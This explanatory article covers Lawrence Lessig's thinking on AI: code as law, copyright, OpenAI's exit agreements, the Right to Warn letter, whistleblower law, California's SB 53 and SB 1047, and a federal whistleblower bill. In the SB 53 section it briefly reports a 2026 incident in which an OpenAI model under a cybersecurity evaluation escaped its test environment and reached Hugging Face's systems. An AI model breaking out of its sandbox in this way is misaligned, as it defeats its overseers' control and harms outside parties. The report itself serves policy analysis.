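# Lawrence Lessig on AI whistleblowers, SB 1047 and the dangers of open frontier models

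## Who is Lawrence Lessig, and what ideas does he bring to AI?

Lawrence Lessig (born 1961) is an American legal scholar and political activist who teaches at Harvard Law School. In the 1990s he became one of the first prominent scholars of internet law. In 2001 he co-founded Creative Commons, a nonprofit that publishes free licences authors can use to let anyone share or adapt their work. He also led the challenge to a 1998 law that extended copyright terms by 20 years, but lost in the Supreme Court in 2003.

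Later in that decade he turned to money in politics. He directed Harvard's centre for ethics from 2009, started a political action committee in 2014 to elect supporters of campaign finance reform, and ran briefly for the Democratic presidential nomination in 2015 on the same issue. His two subjects overlapped in 2021, when Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, released a large set of internal company documents and testified to Congress. Lessig represented her in the early stages. Since 2024 he has represented former OpenAI employees without charge and, though he co-founded Creative Commons, has argued against releasing the most capable AI models freely.

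Most of what Lessig says about AI comes from two ideas he held long before ChatGPT. The first is that software governs people much as law does, and the second is that dependence on money has left American government unable to respond to obvious dangers.

### Code is law

Lessig set out the first idea in *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999). According to the Berkman Klein Center, Harvard's institute for internet research, the book soon supplied much of the vocabulary for debates about regulating the internet. Lessig describes four forces that constrain what a person does. Law threatens a penalty, social norms work through other people's disapproval, and markets work through price. The fourth, architecture, is the way a place or thing is built. It works whether or not people choose to obey, so a locked door stops even a burglar who has never heard of the law against burglary.

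Lessig uses smoking as an example. The law forbids selling cigarettes to minors, norms keep a passenger from lighting up in someone else's car without asking, and price limits how many packs a smoker buys. The cigarette's design, or architecture, matters too, since more nicotine makes it harder to quit. Online, the architecture is software, or code, which is why Lessig says that code is law. Whoever writes the code decides what users can do, and that is usually a company that no voter chose. A government can also act through norms, prices and architecture, for instance by taxing cigarettes or ordering a change in a product's design. Many people in the 1990s thought that the internet was by nature beyond regulation. Lessig replied that its nature was a set of design decisions, and that companies and governments could make different ones.

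A political campaign that wants to use AI to fake a video of its opponent can illustrate the four forces. This analysis is not Lessig's own, but two parts of it come from an interview about AI, TikTok and free speech that he gave to Nilay Patel of The Verge in October 2023. The newsletter AIPressRoom reposted the interview.

- **Law:** Lessig proposed that every campaign treasurer swear, on penalty of perjury, that the campaign spent no money on AI-generated content.
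- **Norms:** Voters and journalists may punish a campaign that fakes a video, provided they can tell.
- **Markets:** A convincing forgery once required actors, a crew and an editor. A generative model cuts that cost to almost nothing.
- **Architecture:** A developer can build its model to refuse the request. Lessig pointed out that OpenAI forbade political uses of its system while plenty of open models could produce the same material.

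The last of these matters most for his later work. Once a user has downloaded a model and can alter it, the developer can no longer rely on the model's refusals to prevent misuse, so the other three forces have to constrain how it is used. The legal part is weaker than Lessig made it sound. He said the oath could stop AI content in American campaigns right away, but in October 2024 a federal judge blocked a narrower California law against deceptive election deepfakes on free speech grounds. Lessig also acknowledged that an oath would not affect foreign governments.

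Readers who search for Lessig's views on AI will also find machine-written books and encyclopedia entries, which are not evidence of what he thinks.

### Institutional corruption

A legislature can regulate code, but Lessig doubts that Congress will. His second idea, institutional corruption, explains why. In a 2013 article, *"Institutional Corruption" Defined*, he defined it as a systemic and strategic influence that is legal, and perhaps even ethical by current standards, but makes an institution less effective by diverting it from its purpose or weakening its ability to achieve it. He counted the loss of public trust as part of the damage where the institution needs that trust to do its job.

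In *Republic, Lost* (2011), Lessig applied the idea to Congress. The framers of the Constitution meant Congress to depend on the people, but its members now also depend on the small group of donors who pay for campaigns. A member who spends a good part of every week asking those donors for money learns what they will tolerate, and begins to drop or soften proposals before anyone complains. The agenda moves toward what donors want, even though no one trades a vote for cash or breaks a law.

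Something similar can happen inside a company. In the Verge interview, Lessig described Haugen's documents as full of good engineers trying to make Facebook safer, for example by keeping it from leading girls toward suicide. Colleagues who cared about engagement, the time and attention that users give the platform, repeatedly overruled them because engagement produced the profits. Lessig did not use the term institutional corruption in the interview, and it fits imperfectly. By his definition, a corrupt institution strays from its purpose, and a defender of Facebook could answer that a commercial company's purpose is to earn money. The charge is stronger against a company that has committed itself to a public purpose, as OpenAI did when it began as a nonprofit.

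Lessig's evidence that money influences technology policy is also uneven. He told Patel that when Haugen testified in 2021, Republicans and Democrats broadly agreed that social media was a serious problem. Then Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez used her first TikTok video to oppose action against TikTok, on the ground that Congress had not yet passed a privacy law. Lessig took this as proof that money had entered the Democratic Party to split the two parties. He cited no donations, and a politician could oppose action for her stated reason without being paid to do so. Patel suggested instead that Congress had failed to legislate because politicians of both parties threaten the platforms with bills they never mean to pass, so that the platforms will favour their side's posts. Lessig agreed that this had happened in 2016 and 2020.

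### AI and an already broken political system

In November 2024 The New Yorker quoted Lessig's view that AI will probably "make an already broken political system even worse", and the Berkman Klein Center relayed the quote. He had explained why to Patel a year earlier.

Lessig starts with the AI that most people were already using without noticing, the recommendation systems that choose what appears in a social media feed. Companies tune them to hold attention, and he thinks hatred and conspiracy theories hold it best. Patel objected that Taylor Swift and Marvel films hold enormous audiences by making people feel good. Lessig accepted the example but said Swift had spent years building her following, while a platform watches its engagement figures week by week. He added that feeling good is no guide to truth, since many people who believe Donald Trump won the 2020 election feel very good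 about defending their country.

Generative AI can produce false speeches and false people in any quantity, and recommendation systems can then find the users who are open to each one. Lessig compared this combination to a shotgun whose pellets have missile guidance. He expected foreign governments to exploit it, and predicted that China would treat Taiwan's January 2024 election as a rehearsal for the American one. He gave no measurements of how much such material changes people's minds.

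Lessig thinks American law has few defences. If China invaded Taiwan, TikTok, whose parent company is Chinese, could promote every American who approved and bury every American who did not. Under the standard reading of the First Amendment, Lessig said, this would be editorial judgment, the most protected thing there is. Patel asked whether Lessig, who had spent years opposing the control of speech through copyright, was now changing sides. Lessig said he was not. He does not want the government to decide who may say what, but he thinks algorithms pose a new kind of problem that the comparison with newspaper editors hides. In 2017, for example, ProPublica found that Facebook was offering advertisers a category called "Jew haters", which software had generated from user data without any employee writing it.

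The example is a good one, but it seems to conflict with Lessig's main argument in *Code*, that people choose how software behaves. The two are compatible because Facebook's staff chose the goal but not the particular result. But then the goal still looks like a human decision, and a court could treat it as the company's speech. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the federal law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell it or see it banned, which is more than Lessig had expected the First Amendment to allow. But the Court relied on the danger to users' data and left his question about manipulated feeds mostly open.

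In the interview, Lessig proposed sheltering some democratic decisions from the media rather than trying to solve the problem through better media regulation, which he called hopeless. His model is the citizens' assembly, a large, representative group of ordinary people who hear the arguments on one issue, deliberate and recommend a decision. Ireland used such bodies before its referendums on same-sex marriage and abortion. In both cases the members backed a change that Lessig says elected politicians could never have supported, and the public then voted for it.

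Lessig himself links these deliberations to AI. Participants meet opponents who turn out to have ordinary worries, such as whether their children will find jobs, and no feed selects what they hear while they talk. Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab, which he had helped start, was about to buy an online deliberation platform and release its code so that schools, churches and even groups of video game players could hold their own deliberations. In May 2025, according to the Berkman Klein Center, he wrote an essay with Deb Roy and Audrey Tang on the need for AI tools that support civic discussion. In this part of his thinking, then, AI is a possible aid as well as a danger.

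An assembly shelters only part of the process. Irish voters made the final decision in a referendum, after a campaign in the ordinary media, and an assembly does nothing to protect that stage. Where no referendum follows, politicians can ignore the assembly's proposals. The French government watered down or dropped many of the proposals from the country's climate assembly, which Lessig also cited.

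By 2023 he was worried about more than elections. He told Patel a second-hand story about a senior developer at a large AI company who had said that his children would not live to see high school. In autumn 2025 he and Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard colleague, taught a course called Legal Architecture for AI National Security Contingencies. It covered how well present and future law could cope with AI, including what the Berkman Klein Center's *We don't know what the risks are* (2026) calls the "runaway threat".

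A second Harvard course, easily confused with that one, is probably Jonathan Zittrain's and not Lessig's. Harvard Law Today's *Are you an AI idealist, alarmist, or skeptic?* (2026) announced it in September 2026 as a course on the values, incentives and anxieties behind AI. The description closely matches Harvard Law School's *Debates On Frontier Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), a catalogue entry for a spring course that sorts opinion into accelerationists, safetyists and skeptics. Curl, in *AI Policy and the Legal System*, credits that three-way scheme to Zittrain.

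### Copyright, and writing with AI

Lessig does not oppose AI in general, and on copyright he takes a position that AI companies would welcome. In *Zombie Copyright* (October 2026), subtitled "Copyright meets yet another technology it does not grok", he goes back to the American copyright statute of 1976, which made protection automatic. Authors had previously had to opt in through a notice or registration. The change seemed harmless when the people who copied things were mostly publishers and record companies. But every use of a work on the internet makes a copy, and emailing a photograph to a friend makes several. The law therefore grew from affecting almost nobody to affecting nearly everybody, though Congress had never decided that it should. Record labels and Hollywood had lobbyists to press for still more protection, while the public had very few, which illustrates his broader argument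 about money and politics.

Lessig made his clearest statement on training data in the Verge interview. He said that using a creative work to learn something "should not be a copyright event", whether the learner is a person or a machine. Reading a book has always been free of copyright control, and he sees training as the equivalent of reading, even though a computer has to make a copy to do it. He therefore considers training to be fair use, the American exception that permits some copying without permission. He said this was his conclusion about the law and not only the policy he would prefer, but it applied only if someone had lawful access to the work. He was also open to paying authors in another way, such as through a compulsory licence, which lets anyone use a work for a set fee. Patel thought the legal question was closer to a coin flip, since a model can reproduce passages from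 the books it learned from. Lessig's comparison with reading does not resolve that objection, because someone who lawfully reads a novel may still infringe copyright by printing out chapters of it.

More surprisingly, given his record, Lessig wants copyright to cover work that people make *with* AI. The US Copyright Office had refused such protection, or at best made it depend on how elaborate the user's prompt was. In its early years the United States gave foreign authors no copyright, so English books sold for less than American ones and American authors suffered. Lessig argues that if AI-generated images carry no copyright, advertisers will likewise use them for free and stop hiring artists. He would grant the right only if the AI system registered the work, with a record of who made it and how, so that a later user could find the owner. Patel replied that a flood of mediocre machine-made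 work would ruin artists regardless of the law. Lessig answered that cheap cameras drove out many professional photographers but left a market for good ones. He still held his view on copyright in October 2025, when he joined others in an amicus brief to the Supreme Court in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, supporting a man whom the Copyright Office had refused a copyright in an AI-generated work.

Lessig also defends people who write with AI. In *Against AI-shaming* (2026), published in November, he described himself as an author who does not use AI to write but objects to shaming those who do. The programmer Simon Willison reprinted the central argument in *A quote from Lawrence Lessig* (2026). Lessig argues that important people have staff who write their speeches and articles, and that everyone knows this and nobody minds. He asks why ordinary people should not have the same privilege, and says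 that if society insists on shaming them for using AI, it should also shame the powerful for using staff.

This is hard to answer as a point about fairness, but it addresses only the complaint that the named author did not write the words. Many objections to AI writing concern other problems, such as invented facts that the author never checked. Those objections weigh more when the writer is a judge, whose reasons decide other people's cases, although American judges have long signed opinions that their law clerks drafted. Lessig discussed AI-written judicial opinions in *Against AI-Shaming v2* (4 December 2026).

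## Why does Lessig say whistleblower law fails AI employees?

American whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report that their employer has broken the law. Lessig argues that this leaves out many of the risks that worry AI employees, who may believe their company is about to release something dangerous even though doing so would be legal. He came to the problem in May 2024 through a narrower dispute over the papers that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign.

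### OpenAI's exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo spent two years at OpenAI, where much of his work was forecasting. He resigned in April 2024 because, he said, he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly in building artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. His exit papers contained a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. He refused to sign, although he understood that he would then lose his vested equity, the stake in OpenAI he had already earned, within 60 days. Gazetteer SF, a San Francisco news site, put the stake at about $1.7 million. *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, put it at roughly 85% of his family's net worth.

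Hardly anyone outside OpenAI knew about these agreements, because people who signed one were forbidden even to admit that it existed. On 17 May Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that the agreements banned criticism for life, in a passage that Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reprints.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X the next day that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop", that the company had never taken any back, and that he had not known about the clause but should have. Vox then reported that senior leaders, including Altman, had signed off on the provisions. OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity whether or not they had signed. It also dropped the clause from its standard exit papers and said it would release people from their old promises unless those promises were mutual.

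OpenAI did not clearly release everyone. In Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* (2024), a newsletter post that collects statements by the people involved, some former employees quote emails "releasing" them, while others had only a notice that OpenAI "does not intend to enforce" the agreement. Beth Barnes, a former employee, noted that under the original contract any change needed both parties' signatures. Piper was nonetheless confident by June that OpenAI had released nearly everyone. The company also kept some financial leverage over former employees. In at least two sales of OpenAI shares, they could sell at most $2 million worth, while current staff could sell up to $10 million, though OpenAI said it expected to offer everyone the same terms in future.

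Lessig thought OpenAI never had the right to make the threat. He told Gazetteer SF that California law treats vested options as wages, and that an employer cannot withhold wages until a departing worker signs a non-disparagement agreement. "That seems pretty clear," he said, but he cited no statute or case.

California law firmly supports part of the argument. The state's Labor Code forbids an employer to demand a release of claims in exchange for wages already due, and Barnes described the OpenAI document as a general release. Whether equity counts as wages is less settled. In *IBM v. Bajorek* (1999), a federal appeals court held that stock options were not wages under California law because an option is a right to buy shares, not money. A decade later, in *Schachter v. Citigroup*, the California Supreme Court let an employer keep restricted stock from a man who quit before it vested, because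 he had not yet earned it. That reasoning helps Lessig, because Kokotajlo's stake had vested. But OpenAI's staff held an unusual kind of unit, a claim on future profits, which neither case addressed. Lessig's argument was good but not clear-cut, and Kokotajlo didn't have to test it because OpenAI backed down.

Even if he had won, he would still have been bound by the confidentiality agreement he signed when he joined OpenAI. Barnes thought confidentiality was the larger obstacle for most people in her position. A critic who uses inside knowledge breaches confidentiality whatever the exit papers say, so a non-disparagement clause adds a restriction only when the criticism rests on public information.

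### The Right to Warn letter

After the Vox story, Lessig offered to represent Kokotajlo for free, and Kokotajlo passed Lessig's name on to others who felt the same way. By mid-June 2024 Lessig had 15 clients, all former OpenAI employees, up from 10 a week earlier. He said he was considering every legal option, including a lawsuit and new legislation, but had hoped that OpenAI would simply let them speak freely. He later filed a court brief for a group of former employees who opposed the company's restructuring.

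He also represented the group behind *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter of 4 June 2024. Kokotajlo and Daniel Ziegler, another former OpenAI employee, organised it, and Lessig did not sign it. Thirteen people did. Eleven worked or had worked at OpenAI, and the other two were a current and a former employee of Google DeepMind. Six withheld their names, including all four who were still at OpenAI. They asked advanced AI companies for four commitments:

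1. Make and enforce no agreement that bars criticism about risk, and do not punish such criticism by interfering with vested economic benefits.
2. Create a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise.
3. Support open criticism, including in public, as long as employees protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
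4. Do not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The signatories accepted that once a company had an adequate anonymous process, employees should use it first. Until then, they wanted to keep the freedom to go public.

Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, objected to that last part. He agreed that whistleblower protections have to exist, but thought the letter would let safety staff disclose confidential material on their own judgement alone, which could itself be dangerous. In his view, a right to discuss risk without revealing secrets would have been enough. He also predicted that product teams would stop inviting safety staff to sensitive meetings. Amanda Askell of Anthropic answered that colleagues had brought her into launch discussions knowing she might delay the launch. Mowshowitz, who sympathised with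 the signatories, backed the first three commitments but thought the fourth went too far.

Samuel (2024), in *OpenAI insiders are demanding a "right to warn" the public*, stressed that the signatories were not asking to give away trade secrets. That is true of the third commitment, but the fourth explicitly covers confidential information, so Achiam had a point. A company could largely avoid the problem by building the process described in the second commitment. OpenAI replied, as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024), that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a safety committee led by board members and its own safety leaders. Neither gives employees an independent body outside the company to turn to.

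Other critics wanted to know what the employees had seen. On the podcast Hard Fork, the journalist Casey Newton told Kokotajlo that people who use ChatGPT had trouble understanding how it would end the world, and Kokotajlo struggled to give examples of recklessness. Newton's newsletter, Platformer, ran a piece headed *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* Kokotajlo answered that his confidentiality agreement limited what he could disclose, and that public information was enough to show the danger of AGI. Lessig would not tell Gazetteer SF how much risk Kokotajlo took by talking, but said all his clients worried about liability if they spoke. Fear of liability explains their silence but doesn't prove that they had anything to disclose. Neel Nanda, the current DeepMind employee, said when he signed that he had nothing to warn about. He wanted the protection in place before anyone needed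 it, and the case for it does not depend on Kokotajlo having a secret.

In an essay for CNN that June, Lessig urged OpenAI and other companies to adopt the letter's commitments. He discussed the possible scope of the right to warn in *Larry Lessig on the Right to Warn of AI Dangers* by Frazier, Lessig and Patja (2024), a podcast episode from the legal publication Lawfare. AIWI reports that he compared the right to fire alarms in schools. The comparison partly answers the worry that insiders may be wrong, since schools accept false alarms so that they don't miss a real one. It fits a private report to a regulator better than publication, because a regulator can investigate and find nothing, whereas nobody can take back a published secret.

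### A skipped safety test

Lessig's main legal point in the CNN essay, as Mowshowitz summarises it, is that employees have a right to report illegal activity, but this right does not help them when unsafe conduct is legal. Suppose that in the summer of 2024 a company has promised to test each new model for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon. The test would take three weeks and a launch date is close, so managers decide to skip it. An engineer finds out, but no statute requires the test.

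If the engineer worked for the federal government, she could report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety even if it broke no law, but the act that gives this right covers only government employees. In private companies, federal protection depends on the type of wrongdoing. Geoffrey Rapp, a law professor quoted by TechTarget, said that AI whistleblowers would have little protection unless they could fit their concern into a category such as securities fraud. If the company had falsely told investors that it always ran the test, the engineer might be protected for reporting that lie but not for reporting the danger.

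California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, is broader. It covers employees in every industry who report a violation of law to a government agency or to someone with authority over them. The engineer need not be right, but she must have reasonable cause to believe that the company broke a law, and dropping a voluntary test does not obviously break one. Her lawyer could argue that the broken promise amounted to false advertising, but she would then be risking her job on that argument.

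Stephen Kohn, a whistleblower lawyer, was more hopeful. He told TechTarget that an AI developer with a valid concern about something catastrophic should fall under the public policy exception, a court-made rule that lets people sue an employer that fires them for a reason that violates public policy. In California, though, the policy has to come from a constitution, statute or regulation. In *Green v. Ralee Engineering* (1998), the state's Supreme Court allowed a suit by an inspector at an aircraft parts maker who said the company had fired him for objecting when it shipped parts that had failed inspection. Federal safety regulations supplied the policy in that case. As Lessig points out, AI engineers have no such regulations to rely on.

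Lessig is less accurate about the country as a whole. New York law protects employees and contractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if no law has been broken. OpenAI is based in California, so New York's law did little for most of Lessig's clients.

Jacob Hilton, one of the signatories, described a similar situation at OpenAI, which had published a plan for testing its models for dangerous abilities, called the Preparedness Framework. He wrote that an employee who discovered that the company had broken such a commitment had nobody to tell except the company. An employee who went public could be fired and sued for damages.

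### What California's SB 53 changed

California first tried to protect AI whistleblowers in SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, including its anti-retaliation clause, in September 2024 (Broad-Cavanagh, 2024, *Governor Newsom Vetoes SB 1047, Rejecting AI Whistleblower Protections*). A year later he signed a narrower bill, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026.

SB 53 would help the engineer, mainly through a section that does not mention whistleblowers. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), that section requires the largest developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. If a developer promises the weapons test in its framework, skipping the test is now illegal and carries a penalty of up to $1 million, so the engineer can report it under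 the old section 1102.5. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* confirms that employees in any job can use this route.

This protection applies only if the promise is in the framework. A promise made in a speech or an internal plan counts only if it amounts to a misleading statement about catastrophic risk, which SB 53 also prohibits. A company can change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. If managers first remove the test from the framework, the engineer has roughly the same protection as in 2024.

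She could then try the new whistleblower sections, which cover dangers that break no law, but they are much narrower. They protect only a "covered employee", someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Nobody yet knows whether that means a handful of safety staff or everyone who works on information security. The danger must also come from a catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. The skipped test would have shown whether the model was dangerous, so without it the engineer may have little evidence that it is.

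A 2026 incident shows how high the threshold is. An OpenAI model undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation escaped its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) imagine an employee who had foreseen this. To be protected under SB 53's danger clause, that employee would have needed reasonable cause to expect harm on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion. The clause does not cover other kinds of concern, including child safety on its own, which is not a catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it. Sayidali and colleagues also describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections and accused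 her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies.

Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed the protection, which in early drafts had covered contractors, board members and corporate officers. "Illusion" is too strong, since every employee can report a violation of SB 53, but excluding contractors matters because AI companies often hire them to test models. LawAI also finds no explicit protection for going public, even when danger is imminent, and considers the $10,000 fine for retaliation trivial for companies this large.

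The remedies are better than the fine suggests. If a covered employee shows that her report contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. Courts can order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give the person who made a report monthly updates on what they have done about it, and normally share reports with directors every quarter. This covers part of what the Right to Warn signatories asked for. SB 53 also bars contracts that stop covered employees from taking these concerns to the authorities, but it does not address promises never to criticise the company in public, like the one OpenAI asked Kokotajlo to make.

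### The federal bill

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would come closer to closing the gap that Lessig described. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the bill in May 2025 with sponsors from both parties. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who tell regulators, Congress or a supervisor about a violation of federal law or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The bill sets no minimum number of deaths for a danger to qualify. An employer that retaliated would owe double back pay, and no contract could waive an employee's rights.

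The phrase about responding appropriately could leave the engineer unprotected. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, point out that she would have to prove both that a danger existed and that the company dealt with it badly. Her managers could reply that they had run a shorter test, and a court would have to decide whether that test was good enough before it could decide whether the law protected her. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to delete the phrase. They also note that the bill does not cover violations of state law, so a breach of SB 53 would not count by itself, and that it does not protect disclosure to the public. The bill also does not mention equity, which OpenAI had used to pressure Kokotajlo.

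BillTrack50 lists no action on the Senate bill after the day Grassley introduced it, when it was referred to committee. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, offered nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In August Sayidali and colleagues were still urging Congress to act, and thought the amendment was the proposal's best chance of a vote.

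Congress could also weaken California's protections. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a House draft by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would override state AI laws for three years. If such a measure removed the duty to follow a published framework, the engineer would no longer be reporting a legal violation, so she would lose her protection even if California's general whistleblower law stayed in force.

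AIWI credits the Right to Warn episode with influencing both SB 53 and the federal bill, and the expert report behind SB 53 refers to the signatories' demands. The federal sponsors had similar concerns, and *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), from Senator Chris Coons's office, gives restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements at AI companies as a reason for the bill. None of this shows that Lessig himself influenced either text, and public comments from him on their whistleblower provisions are hard to find.

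## Why did Lessig back SB 1047 and oppose releasing all model weights?

SB 1047 would have given the engineer in the skipped-test example a legal violation to report, because it required developers of the largest models to test them before release. Senator Scott Wiener introduced the California bill in February 2024, and both houses passed it at the end of August. Lessig campaigned for it, and that summer he also argued that companies should not release the weights of their most capable models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and whoever has them can run and alter the model. Critics said the bill would end open releases and Lessig said it would not restrict them at all, but its text would have restricted them without ending them.

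### What the bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to "covered models". A new model counted only if its training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that computing cost more than $100 million at market prices. Fine-tuning, which adjusts a model's weights by training it on more data, produced a new covered model if it took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. In June 2024 a RAND researcher told TIME that no existing system met the definition.

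The bill was meant to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The term also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model that acted with little human oversight and did what would be a serious crime if a person did it. Other harms of similar gravity counted, but not harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

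Before training began, the developer had to secure the model against theft, be able to shut it down promptly, and publish a safety protocol, with redactions where necessary. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test for critical harm and when it would shut the model down. Before release, the developer had to run the tests, keep the results, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. From 2026 an outside auditor would check compliance every year. The developer would have 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's Attorney General, who could sue for violations.

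SB 1047's whistleblower clause went further than the California law that Lessig had considered inadequate. It protected employees who told the authorities that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if their employer had broken no law. It also covered contractors who worked on such risks.

### Lessig's case for the bill

On 7 August 2024 Lessig signed a letter to California's leaders with three prominent computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) called SB 1047 the "bare minimum for effective regulation". The bill did not require licences, let companies assess their own risks, and did not make them liable for catastrophes that were not their fault. The signatories thought some catastrophic risks could emerge within years, though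 they gave no probabilities, and that within one year rejecting the bill would look even more clearly mistaken. Lessig told TIME that no place was better suited to regulate first than California, because so many leading AI firms were there.

Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, opposed the bill the same day in a letter to Wiener, which the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) published. On 15 August she and seven other House Democrats from California wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom, as Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) describes. Lessig replied on 30 August in an essay for The Nation, *Big Tech Is Very Afraid of a Very Modest AI Safety Bill* (2024). By then the legislature had substantially amended the bill, so he was partly assessing objections to an earlier version against the amended text.

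Lofgren thought the science was too young. She wrote that the bill required firms to follow guidance that NIST, the federal standards agency, had not yet written, and that it focused on hypothetical dangers while largely ignoring deepfakes and discrimination. Lessig replied, correctly, that developers only had to "consider" such guidance. He added that nobody should reject a bill about wildfires because it does nothing about floods, and that the absence of mass casualties so far was no objection to a bill meant to prevent them. But he did not answer Lofgren's more practical point, that developers had no standard test for whether a model could cause critical harm. Under the bill, courts would have considered, among other things, how a developer's protocol compared with those of similar developers, so a careless industry could have set itself a low standard.

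The members also said the bill would hold the original developer liable when someone else misused its model. Lessig answered that misuse alone created no liability. A developer had to take reasonable care against unreasonable risks, which he said ordinary tort law already demands whatever a software licence says. He was right, but the duty expressly covered later versions of the model, and critical harm included harm that a release "materially enabled". A developer that carelessly released weights could therefore have been liable for harm that someone else caused with them. Mark Surman, the president of Mozilla, feared liability even for a developer that had run the proper tests. The bill gave that developer a good defence but did not guarantee that it would avoid liability.

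Lofgren warned that no entrepreneur would build on an AI system if its developer could switch it off at any time. The bill's shutdown requirement covered only models that the developer controlled. Wiener (2024), in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, confirmed that it ended once the developer had open-sourced the model, and Lessig read it the same way. He also argued that shutdown capability would make open models more attractive to build on, as if they came with circuit breakers. That argument conflicts with his reading of the bill, because a downloaded copy is outside the developer's control and a company building on it gets no such protection.

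The members cited a report from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration that advised the government not to restrict open models for the time being. Lessig, who misattributed the report to NIST, agreed with its advice and said that nothing in SB 1047 would "restrict access" to models. This was his weakest claim, because one clause barred developers from making a covered model publicly available if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable critical harm.

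That ban applied to closed models too, but it would have restricted open ones more, because the developer would have had to assess what people might do by modifying the model and could not take the weights back if the assessment proved wrong. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), the bill's supporters believed amendments had substantially resolved the concerns about open-source models. After the last committee changes, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) still expected the bill to push developers toward closed models.

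### How the thresholds would have worked

Suppose a developer spends $120 million on computing to train a model, using more than 10²⁶ operations, and releases the weights. One firm then fine-tunes the model for $2 million, and another for $12 million.

| Who | Position under SB 1047 |
|---|---|
| Original developer | Has all the duties of a covered model's developer, except shutting down copies it does not control |
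| Firm spending $2 million | Has no developer's duties |
| Firm spending $12 million, with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations | Becomes the developer of a new covered model |
| Firm spending $12 million, with fewer operations | Has no developer's duties, and its version is a derivative of the original |

Supporters usually described the fine-tuning threshold in dollars alone. In *Setting the Record Straight*, written for Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors, Gandhi said that responsibility for safety passed to the fine-tuner above $10 million. Lessig used the same figure, though he said he was simplifying. The bill also required a minimum number of operations. If the original developer paid $120 million for just 10²⁶ operations, a fine-tuner spending $12 million at the same price would get 10²⁵, a third of that minimum. The price of computing would have to fall by two-thirds before that fine-tuner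 took over responsibility. Until then, the original developer would owe a duty of care over a version it might never have seen.

The $2 million version reveals an apparent drafting mistake. The bill counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, so, read literally, it left out cheaper modifications. The original developer would still have had to consider them, because its protocol had to address the risks of later modification. If the developer broke the rules and harm followed, the Attorney General could have sought damages and, for a first violation, a penalty of up to $12 million (10% of the training cost).

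### The veto and the laws that followed

Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill on 29 September. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe, but he objected to regulating models by their size and cost. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the basic functions of a large model, whether or not anyone used it in a high-risk setting. He wanted rules based on an empirical study of where AI capabilities were heading.

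Wiener replied that Newsom was complaining both that the bill did too little and that it did too much. Still, the complaint that it did too little had some merit. A state agency could have updated the computing threshold from 2027, but the $100 million minimum training cost would have stayed, adjusted only for inflation. The bill would therefore not have covered a dangerous model that was cheap to train.

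In *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), the sponsors listed Lessig among the experts available for comment, but no first-hand response from him to the veto has been found. Before the veto, he wrote in The Nation that the bill's defeat would show the power of money in American politics and the country's inability to deal with even its gravest threats. The intense industry lobbying doesn't fully explain the veto. Newsom signed 17 other AI bills that year, according to Roll Call, and Wiener had said that some of the companies fighting SB 1047 also opposed other pending AI bills.

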